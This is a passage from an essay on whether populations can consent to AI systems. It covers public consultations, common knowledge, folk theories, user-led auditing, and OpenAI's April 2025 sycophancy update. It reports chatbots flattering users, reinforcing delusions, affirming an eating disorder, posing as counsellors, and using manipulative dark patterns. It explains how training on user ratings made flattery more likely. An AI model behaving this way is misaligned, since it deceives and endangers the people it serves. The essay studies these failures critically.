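The forums gave better advice than a quick survey would have, because participants had time to think and could learn from each other. They also drew on the general public instead of a company's customers, so they could include people who do not use AI. But Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says that the feedback complements what the company hears from experts and others. Meta's summary of the forum in 2025 lists participants' views but does not name any product that changed as a result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six companies, so the forum did not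 advise the makers of some of the most widely used assistants.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to gather public input regularly. In each of its Global Dialogues, roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions online and vote on each other's answers. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round it developed with the organisers of Stanford's industry forum to find out how far people would trust agents and which trade-offs they would accept. It argues that companies are already making decisions about trust and trade-offs by deploying agents, whether or not anyone has discussed them.

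Repeated consultations can detect changes in opinion that a single forum would miss. If support for agents falls after a well-publicised accident, the next round could show that a company's old evidence of public approval is out of date. But the earlier rounds did not give permission, so a later one could not withdraw it.

### Letting an AI write the group's statement

All these exercises have to turn many answers into a few sentences, and whoever writes those sentences has a lot of influence. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to write them, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 participants in total.

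A small group receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age, and each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising. The members then rate and rank these drafts themselves. Each member writes a criticism of the winning draft, the system produces revised versions, and the members choose again.

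Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals, so this narrow preference does not show that the machine could replace a skilled facilitator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. An online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

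A conflict of interest could keep such a system from fairly helping people judge AI. It would be unwise for a company to let its own model summarise what people dislike about that model, or for the public to trust the summary.

Even an honest mediator might make consent look stronger than it is. Suppose four members of a group want an agent to read their messages only if it asks each time, and the fifth wants it never to read them. All five might endorse the statement "Agents should read messages only with appropriate safeguards." The company could then take it as permission for an agent that reads messages without asking, which none of them would accept. Searching for statements that people will endorse somewhat favors vague ones. Vagueness may be harmless when the goal is to find common ground, but permission needs to be precise.

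The Habermas Machine also does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that a chatbot does not keep their conversations, the machine may help them agree on a statement based on that mistake.

Someone other than the developer under discussion should run the mediator. Participants should be able to see the rejected drafts and propose their own wording, and a human could write a competing summary for some of the groups. The system's own procedure also helps, since people are good at noticing when a summary leaves out their own objection. With these safeguards, an AI mediator could probably help large numbers of people give advice. Before people vote on a permission, I would still want a human to check its wording for loopholes.

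### Polls and "strong public buy-in"

An ordinary opinion poll does well on one of the four tests, because a good sample of the population includes people who never use AI. But respondents choose between answers someone else wrote, usually without having thought about the question, and nobody has to act on the result.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for the development of superintelligence to be prohibited until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". An accompanying poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, while only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

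The poll only measures opinion, but the demand for buy-in is more ambitious than any of the developers' exercises. It makes "no" the default, so the public would only have to withhold its support, not act to stop anything. If governments turned the statement into law, companies would have to obey it.

The statement is much less clear about what would count as buy-in. It does not say whose public has to agree, how large a majority is "strong", or who would measure it. If 70 per cent of Americans and 40 per cent of Europeans were in favour, somebody would have to decide whether that was enough. "Buy-in" also describes an attitude, which a population might acquire from a good advertising campaign. The statement may leave these details open because it is short and needed many signatures. But before the demand could work as a condition, someone would have to turn it into a procedure with a question,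 an electorate and a threshold.

| | Could people refuse deployment? | Did they set the agenda? | Did it include affected non-users? | Did the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | No | Partly: they wrote rules, which organisers filtered | Only if they followed AI news | No |
| Konya's guidelines, funded by OpenAI | No | Partly: researchers chose the topics | Partly, within the US | No |
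| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | No | No | Partly, if they read English | No |
| Stanford's forums | No | Mostly no | Partly, within a few countries | No |
| Global Dialogues | No | Mostly no | Partly | No |
| Opinion polls | No | No | Yes, with a good sample | No |
| "Strong public buy-in" | Yes, if it became law | No | Unclear | Only if it became law |

The Habermas Machine is missing from the table because it is a method of drafting, and no company's decision depended on the experiments.

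### Good advice and unearned legitimacy

Developers can reasonably reply that they never asked for consent. They argue that public advice makes models better. Anthropic (2023) argues in a policy memo that this advice can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and the disability principle is a good example. Anthropic's staff could have thought of it themselves, but they had not included it until members of the public suggested it. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run Meta's forums, adds that such discussions are feasible and produce recommendations companies can use.

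This case is sound, though the evidence for it is still thin, since the improvement in bias comes from one test of small models. A company does not need anyone's consent to ask for advice, and a default that reflects what 1,000 people outside the company said is likely to be better than one that reflects only what its employees prefer.

The critics' strongest point is about the legitimacy companies claim after consulting the public. OpenAI says a key goal of its work is to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models. Huang and colleagues were more cautious and avoided strong claims that their participants represented the will of the American public. Abiri argues that even when a company is open about its rules, the people those rules govern have not authorised it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Belshaw quotes, similarly says that Claude's constitution "lacks a traditional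 source of legitimacy".

Public input can confer a little legitimacy, because a company that listens and gives reasons treats people better than one that does neither. But that legitimacy covers only the questions that people could influence. If 1,000 participants help to choose how a chatbot discusses politics, the company can say that it consulted the public on that question. It cannot cite them to defend releasing the chatbot, training it on users' conversations or turning it into an agent, because it never asked them about those decisions.

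A public consultation is for show if no answer could have changed what the company did, but the company still presents it as evidence of public support. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's experiment were not for show, since both led to changes, though small ones. Meta's forums are harder to judge because outsiders cannot easily trace the recommendations to changes in its products.

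Companies could make the charge easier to test by announcing beforehand which decisions are still open and what results would change their plans. Afterwards they could publish each recommendation with the decision and the reason for it. OpenAI partly did this when it disclosed proposals it had turned down. It could also have asked its 1,000 participants whether the new wording was what they had meant.

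## What it is for a population to understand an AI system

Public consultations inform at most the people who take part. A population's consent, like a patient's, would have to be informed, but what that means is less obvious for a population because a group can know something in several ways.

### Four ways for a group to know something

Suppose an assistant flatters people. It calls weak essays excellent and reckless plans brave. At first only a few people know this, perhaps engineers at the company who have measured it.

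Now suppose the engineers never measured it, but users have seen parts of the pattern. A teacher sees the assistant praise her pupils' worst essays, and a bank clerk sees it praise hopeless business plans. Each assumes it does this only with that kind of work. Anyone who put their observations together would see that the assistant flatters people in general, but nobody has. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact.

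Later, every user has noticed the flattery, though each may think she is the only one. Philosophers call this mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge when everyone knows about the flattery, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. If E(*f*) means that everyone in the group knows a fact *f*, and E²(*f*) means that everyone knows E(*f*), then common knowledge of *f* is

C(*f*) = E(*f*) and E²(*f*) and E³(*f*) and so on.

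A puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss shows why the extra levels matter. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and concluded from the announcement that he was muddy. Bob said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

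Without the announcement, Alice could not have reasoned like this, because for all she knew, Bob saw no mud and did not know there was any. The father told the children nothing new about the mud, but he let each of them know that the other knew there was some. Telling each child the same thing in secret would not have helped.

### Why nobody complains about the flattery

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Common knowledge seems to require something impossible, an endless series of thoughts about other people's thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that Lewis avoided this problem by distinguishing what people believe from what they have reason to believe. A public announcement gives everyone reason to believe a fact, and reason to believe that everyone else has the same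 reason. Nobody has to think through the whole series, as long as people can expect others to draw the same conclusion from the announcement.

Michael Chwe, a political scientist who popularised the idea of common knowledge, explains in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (Farrell, 2015) that many people will join a protest only if enough others do, so they need to know that others know about it. Complaints about an assistant can work similarly. Suppose 500 of its 1,000 users have noticed that it flatters them, and each would complain if she expected at least 300 others to. If each thinks she is the only one who has noticed, nobody complains, and the company may assume they are content.

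Now a newspaper reports that half of all users have noticed. Each of the 500 learns that others have noticed too, and that those others have also learned this, so all of them can expect enough support to speak up. If the company had instead privately sent each user the same figure, she would not have known whether the others had received it, and could not have counted on their support.

Chwe describes an experiment in a Mexican village where researchers played people a radio-style soap opera about violence against women. It had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it did affect those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. This was one village, and a meeting also lets people talk, so publicity may not explain the whole difference. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe 1998) applies the same idea to advertising,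 where "social" goods tend to be advertised on popular and expensive television shows.

A company that changes its assistant should therefore say in its notice that the notice is going to every user, and publish it where non-users can see it too. But a publicized claim can still be false, which is why Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge". If the newspaper had wrongly reported that the assistant flattered only paying customers, that error would also have become common knowledge in his sense.

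### What there is to understand

A person who understands the flattering assistant knows how it typically behaves, so she can predict that it will praise her plan for a bakery whether or not the plan is any good. She knows its limits, for example that it can't check whether her town needs another bakery. She knows how it can fail badly, for example by congratulating someone for stopping their medication. She also knows that the company can make it more or less flattering next week without asking her.

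Trusting a system is different from understanding it, since people can trust what they don't understand, and understanding may give them a reason to stop. A frequent user may also be familiar with an assistant without being able to predict when it will mislead her. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study of "dark patterns" in chatbots, which they define as manipulative or deceptive ways of interacting that steer users, whether or not anyone designed them to. All 34 participants were between 18 and 29 and had used a language model at least five times in the past month, and 16 used one every day.

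Each participant read 11 short scenarios with two possible replies from a chatbot, one of which contained a dark pattern. The researchers did not tell participants this, but asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Participants noticed in 31 of 34 cases when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, and in 29 when it posed as a licensed counsellor. But they noticed excessive flattery in only 17 cases, and padding that prolonged the conversation in 19. They often took these for ordinary politeness or thoroughness. One participant said of a chatbot's inflated guess at a user's IQ, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right".

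The sample is small and young, and people who are not looking for manipulation would probably notice less of it. The study found no clear relationship between how well participants thought they understood language models and how many patterns they recognised, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people to rate their own knowledge.

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) surveyed teachers using 15 self-rating statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and 25 test questions, most of which described a realistic problem in teaching. It reports a misalignment between the self-ratings and the test results. A teacher may sincerely agree that she can recognise AI and still get the test questions wrong.

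There is little evidence of what whole populations know about AI, as opposed to what they think they know. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, relies on self-assessment. About 51 per cent of generative AI users reported no training in the technology, compared with 76 per cent of non-users. Users claimed considerably more knowledge overall than non-users, but were only slightly more confident that they could tell AI-written text from human writing. These answers help show who has had a chance to learn, but not how many people could correctly say what a chatbot does with their conversations.

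A technical explanation may not help much either. A user who learns that a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, still cannot tell whether it will flatter her or how well it will answer questions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the example of a language model connected to genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44, even though all of them predicted tokens.

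### What people can leave to experts

Nobody has time to learn all this about every product. A person with a nut allergy relies on laboratories to find traces of nuts, and only needs to read the label and know what it means for her. Users of an AI assistant can similarly rely on experts to measure how often the assistant flatters people, find the cause and test a remedy.

But the user herself still needs to know which of her normal expectations she is giving up. An expert can tell her that the assistant keeps notes on what she says about her relatives, but she is the one who knows what her brother told her in confidence.

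Experts are worth relying on only if somebody can check their work. Experts need enough access to test the product people actually use, and freedom to publish results the company dislikes. If the only experts with access work for the company, users who rely on them are trusting the company. Experts should also describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. An ordinary user cannot judge the statistics, but she can find out who paid for the work, whether independent experts agree, and whether the experts' earlier warnings turned out to be right.

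Experts also have to study people using the system, not just the system itself. Lin describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed cases hardly better than doctors without it, though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources. Experts could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

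### Folk theories and how communities build them

People who cannot inspect a system still need to predict what it will do, so they form folk theories, which are informal explanations based on experience. Experts have them too. As Lin points out, "folk" describes the type of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who gives it.

Shi and colleagues found that their participants explained the chatbot in three ways. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, while others said it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who attribute intentions to a chatbot may lower their guard, as they would with a friendly person, while people who deny it any intentions may overlook subtle manipulation. This is plausible, but they did not measure either effect.

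These theories may also affect whom people hold responsible. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Someone who thinks inventing references is just the model's nature has little reason to demand that the company fix it, and so may accept a preventable failure.

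Folk theories can be useful even if they are wrong. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of partly self-driving cars. One thought his car became overwhelmed when too many people and vehicles were around. Another thought his needed enough to look at, since it seemed to have trouble on empty roads in North Dakota and Montana. A third believed the car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a traffic cone. These theories helped drivers decide when to take the wheel, but the drivers had no way to check them, and a software update could make even a good theory out of date.

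People who compare their experiences can combine knowledge that nobody had put together before. Perry and Ammari cite a study of Chinese social media users who developed theories about what makes posts visible, shared them across platforms, and used them to promote posts together. Some of these theories conflicted, and the resulting power struggles within groups weakened their campaigns. A community can also settle on a theory because a popular member believes it or because it makes a good story. The teacher and the bank clerk might correctly notice that the assistant flatters people, but agree that it does so to sell subscriptions, when the real cause is that raters preferred flattering answers during training. They would then be wrong about how to change the behaviour.

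### Six common misconceptions

Lin argues that many debates about language models rest on folk theories that take something true and treat it as the whole story.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Lin's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Their basic training teaches them to predict the next token | Further training and tools change what a product can do, so judge the whole product |
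| They give the average of the internet | Default answers are often bland | A model learns a wide range of possible answers, and prompts and settings affect which ones people get |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources, so check whether a particular passage is a copy |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store information separately | Find out where the product keeps information and how it reuses it |
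| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and no neutral version lies underneath |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Ask which tasks a system does reliably, and don't infer beliefs or feelings from fluent writing |

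The misconception about memory matters most for consent. A chatbot can draw on information in its weights, in the current conversation, or in files that the company keeps and adds to later prompts. If Helen asks her chatbot about her brother's depression, the company could store her words in a file, even though the weights don't change while she types. If she knows only about the weights, she might assume that the chatbot will forget what she said about him.

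The idea of a removable filter matters for deciding who is responsible. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In the official app it refused to answer some political questions, or gave the party line, partly because of its training and partly because separate filters monitored the conversation. Outside groups later altered the weights to produce versions that answered. When outsiders cannot download a model, they cannot easily tell which part of the system causes a refusal.

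Lin drew these misconceptions from slogans, policies and earlier studies, and did not measure how many people hold them. The correction about human-like thinking is also more contested than the others, because philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have anything like beliefs. An inaccurate rule can sometimes protect people better than an accurate one. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin rightly objects that this lumps together products with very different rules on storage, but an author who follows the warning will keep a patient's records out of a chatbot even if she knows nothing about the types of memory.

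### Why a shared system is hard to know

Users of a shared AI system have more difficulty learning from each other's experience than users of a household appliance, which does much the same thing in every kitchen. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the product usually picks among them partly by chance, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers. The product may also adapt its answers to what it has stored about each user. If the assistant praises one person's plan and criticises another's, they may not be able to tell whether the difference came from chance, their stored profiles, different models or the plans themselves.

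Individuals can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers, and each user receives 300 answers a month. In a given month, about 74 per cent of users will see no dangerous advice, 22 per cent will see it once and may dismiss it as a fluke, and about 4 per cent will see it more than once. Yet a million such users would together receive about 300,000 pieces of dangerous advice. This evidence is scattered among people who mostly have no reason to suspect a pattern. The company can search its own records for such a pattern, while users would have to pool their experiences, for example through incident reports.

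What people learn about an assistant can also stop being true. If an update makes the assistant less flattering, millions of people may go on discounting its praise as much as before. If an update makes it more flattering, people who had good reason to rely on its praise will trust it too much, and they may not find out until something goes wrong.

Asking an assistant about itself is unreliable because its reply is generated text, which need not be based on an inspection of its weights or on information about its latest update. One of Shi's participants had often seen ChatGPT give links that did not match its claims. When she asked which article it had used, it would name the wrong one. If an assistant tends to flatter users, its answer to a question about that tendency may well be flattering too.

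### When a population is informed enough to consent

A population could count as informed about a decision if it met four conditions. Suppose the decision is whether a chatbot may keep notes on people its users mention. First, independent experts should have tested the feature, combined their findings with users' reports, and published what the notes typically contain, how often they are wrong, and what happens if someone steals them.

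Most of the people affected should also understand the main facts, and someone should test whether they do. Researchers could ask a random sample, including non-users, whether the chatbot can keep notes on someone who has never used it, who can read the notes, and who can change the rules. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about three percentage points. But an average can hide poor understanding in a small group. If only 40 per cent of the most at-risk tenth know about the notes, but 90 per cent of everyone else does, the overall figure is still 85 per cent. Researchers should therefore report results for vulnerable groups separately, and the pass mark should be higher when a mistake could do serious harm.

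The main findings should be public enough that people expect others to know them too. Otherwise, people who object may stay silent because each thinks she is alone. Finally, the approval should lapse if the company makes a change that would alter people's answers, such as sharing the notes with advertisers, but not if it only improves the spelling in the notes.

Even then, some people will not have understood, which matters when the company needs a particular person's permission. If Helen's brother doesn't know about the notes, his consent isn't informed, however well other people score.

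Critics could say that no technology has ever met such a standard. Few passengers can explain why an aeroplane stays up, and electricity reached most homes before anyone had tested what the residents knew about it. Common knowledge looks even less attainable, since Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot, strictly speaking, achieve it when messages may fail to arrive. If two generals must attack together but their messengers may be captured, each message needs a confirmation, each confirmation needs another, and no number of them is enough. According to *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015), ordinary human coordination never reaches the ideal and relies on rules of thumb instead. Paternotte (2011), in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, complains that existing accounts are either too strong for people with limited minds or too weak to describe what such people know.

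The four conditions avoid this objection because they don't require an endless series of beliefs, or require every user to understand neural networks. A notice that most people see, and expect others to have seen, is usually enough for them to speak up together, as a newspaper report was for the 500 users. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that groups can often attain, which correspond to people acting within a fixed period instead of at exactly the same moment.

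The comparison with aeroplanes is harder to answer. Passengers know roughly what a flight involves and what could go wrong, and they leave the rest to engineers and regulators whom others can check. The standard allows a similar division of labour. But we don't usually claim that people who live under a flight path consented to the flights, only that a legitimate authority approved them. Most decisions about AI systems will probably also rest on this kind of approval rather than on consent. A population could know enough to consent to a narrow rule, such as one on whether chatbots may keep notes on third parties, but could hardly know enough to consent to the release of a new general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list.

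## How people find out together what a system does wrong

Users can find failures together that most of them would miss alone. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000. A user who has 500 conversations with it has about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing this. A million such users would together see it about 50,000 times.

A tester at the company is only slightly better off than a single user. She has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure in 1,000 test conversations, and would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, together they would have 30,000 about every 15 seconds. Ordinary use can therefore expose failures that careful testing missed, provided that people share what they see.

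### Why stories do not give a rate

Suppose one in 100 of those 50,000 encounters leads someone to post about it online. The 500 posts, if genuine, show that the failure happens, but not how often. The same 500 posts would appear if the failure were ten times rarer but upset people so much that one in ten posted. A news report could also double the number of posts without the failure becoming more common, because more people would know what to look for.

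To estimate how often a system fails, someone has to check a random sample of conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong. Even a large sample gives only a rough estimate for rare failures. An investigator who found ten failures in 100,000 conversations could conclude only that the true rate was probably between about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 5,400. Usually only the company has the records needed to draw such a sample. The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* describes press stories about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and its writer wanted to know how often this happened but could not tell from the stories.

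Some failures are serious enough that how often they happen hardly matters. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases where one instance is enough from cases that need a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", nobody had to show that it did this often. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advert linking it with an arrest record, she had to search for many other names to find out whether race made a difference. Similarly, one reply from an AI assistant telling a patient to stop taking her insulin is enough to justify a complaint, but finding out whether the assistant gives women worse advice than men requires comparing its replies to both.

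### From a cropped photograph to a changed product

Shen and colleagues call it *everyday algorithm auditing* when ordinary people detect, test and publicise harmful behaviour in a system they use. They collected 15 cases and found four phases: someone notices a problem, they tell others, the group proposes and tests possible causes, and someone fixes the problem. Many audits stop early or go back and forth between phases.

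Their fullest example began in September 2020, when a researcher named Colin Madland noticed that the video-calling service Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side on Twitter. Twitter used an algorithm to crop wide pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. When he swapped the two halves and posted the picture again, the preview still showed only him.

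Other users joined in. One put Mitch McConnell, a white American senator, at one end of a very long image and Barack Obama at the other, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the algorithm might prefer McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, but McConnell appeared again when the ties were swapped. People then tried different backgrounds, levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer explained that the algorithm predicted which part of a picture people were most likely to look at, and did not use facial recognition.

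Thousands of people took part, and many newspapers covered the story. Twitter replied that it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. It later offered rewards to people who found other biases in its software.

Besides collecting complaints, these users tested rival explanations and published the results. They still could not measure the size of the bias, because people chose which pictures to try and shared the most striking ones. In 2021, Twitter ran its own tests and reported a 4 per cent difference from equal treatment in favour of white people. The users were right that there was a bias, but anyone who had seen only the pictures of McConnell and Obama would have thought it much larger.

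The attention a complaint gets is also a poor guide to whether it is true. Small businesses on the review site Yelp suspected from about 2011 that it hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They compared cases on Yelp's own forums, and Yelp faced almost 700 lawsuits, but none succeeded and nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com found that even if they gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything, the site scored it 2.5 out of 10. A researcher confirmed this, but it got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp complaint drew more attention because the business owners had more to lose and a place to talk to each other, while the hotel guests could communicate only through their reviews.

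### Warnings about what users cannot see

Users cannot see what a company stores, so they cannot photograph it as they would a bad crop. *Privacy Concerns and ChatGPT* (Zaman, Joshi and Wu, 2025) studied how people deal with this problem on Reddit, using 426 posts and about 1,900 comments written in three forums between November 2022 and May 2025.

People warned each other that ChatGPT might store whatever they typed, and over time these warnings became informal rules, such as treating the chatbot like a public place. They also compared privacy settings and corrected each other's instructions for switching off the chat history. People with technical skills recommended models that run on a person's own computer. Others had given up on privacy and saw losing it as a condition of using a convenient product.

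The rule about treating a chatbot as public protects even people who don't know what the company stores, as does the American Psychological Association's warning to authors. The advice about settings is harder to trust, because users can't inspect the company's servers. Zaman and colleagues describe how users came to agree on what works, but that agreement is weak evidence that a setting does what they think. The study also can't show how common these worries are, since the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "concerns" and "distrust". Forums like these are useful for spreading caution and practical help, but the facts about storage have to come from the company or from someone with the power to check.

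### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually informative about how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, various reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

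Before the release, results from OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions, a decision it now calls wrong.

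The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery, which people tend to enjoy. A user whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant has little reason to give the answer a thumbs-down, and she may see the problem only when she learns that ChatGPT calls everyone's plans brilliant. Comparing answers shows users how common the flattery is, and it can also change how each of them judges the answer she received.

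Users soon compared what they had seen. A post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model called people visionary and sometimes divine. Others tested the model deliberately, and a single reply could be enough to show that something had gone badly wrong. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy, which ChatGPT supplied.

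OpenAI had started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the written instructions that steer the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

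In that first, short explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, which Willison compared to a good report on why a computer service had gone down. OpenAI revealed only in the second account that some testers had noticed a problem before the release. Someone who read only the first could have thought that the flattery had surprised everyone at OpenAI.

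Users discovered the behaviour, but they could not have learned about the reward signals or the testers' doubts unless OpenAI told them. Neither account includes an estimate of how many conversations the update affected or how many people acted on bad advice. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future, to explain their known limitations, and to hold back releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality. Without an announcement, users could not have agreed to this particular update, even by continuing to use the system.

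### Audits from outside

Outside researchers can run more systematic tests than forum users, but they have to test the product that ordinary people use. Most researchers use an API, a connection through which software sends text straight to a model, because it is cheap and easy to automate. Ordinary people use an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the website. They used the same 14 opening messages with each model on each route, on topics such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand. The team graded each reply for four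 kinds of good behaviour, such as suggesting professional help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it was also 40 times as likely to suggest outside help. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two, and behaved worse on the website. A researcher who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated ChatGPT-4o's bad behaviour on the website and underestimated ChatGPT-5's. On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, which fits what many users claimed when it replaced the older model. But it still flattered the simulated user nearly once per reply.

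The researchers also compared their API results from October 2025 with a similar test from August. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but in October it showed clearly more good than bad. The results for ChatGPT-4o had barely changed, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't fully explain the shift. The name of the API version ended in "latest", so researchers could tell that it might change, but not when or how.

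This is a small study. Its human graders agreed only moderately, a machine played the user, and real conversations about delusions can go on for far more than 20 turns. It measures what the chatbot does in certain difficult conversations but doesn't estimate how many people have them. Kirgis and colleagues say the public has little information beyond anecdotes and a few reports by the companies themselves.

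### Where reports go

The AI Incident Database, one of several more formal channels for collecting failures, opened in 2020 and gathers reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm caused by AI systems. A hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool can look up what has gone wrong with similar ones. But the database cannot give a failure rate, since it does not record how often a system worked properly, and it will tend to miss failures that no journalist covered.

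People can report flaws to a company before anybody is hurt. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt practices common in software security. Outsiders would report flaws in a standard format, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. Companies would run programmes to receive these reports and promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

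This would help most with failures that a tester can produce on demand, such as a chatbot revealing private data in response to a particular prompt. It would help less with a slight tendency to flatter, which may look harmless in any one conversation. A report that goes only to the company leaves the public uninformed, so the proposal would work better with a deadline after which whoever found the flaw may publish it.

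A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it has run on it. It is often the only public source for what a company knew at release, and Kirgis and colleagues mention a lawsuit that cites one as evidence that OpenAI's testing was inadequate. But a card can include results only for what the company tested. A card for the April update would have had no result for flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in these cards for "big new launches", and the April update probably would not have qualified, since OpenAI did not announce it.

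Independent investigators can ask questions that the company did not, but how much they find depends on their access. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares OpenAI's statements about the flattery with what the company did, but relies on publicly reported information. Kirgis's team could test the product but could not see how it had changed between August and October. An investigator with access to a random sample of conversations, under strict rules to protect users' privacy, could estimate how often a failure occurs, which nobody can do without that access.

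### Ninety-seven days

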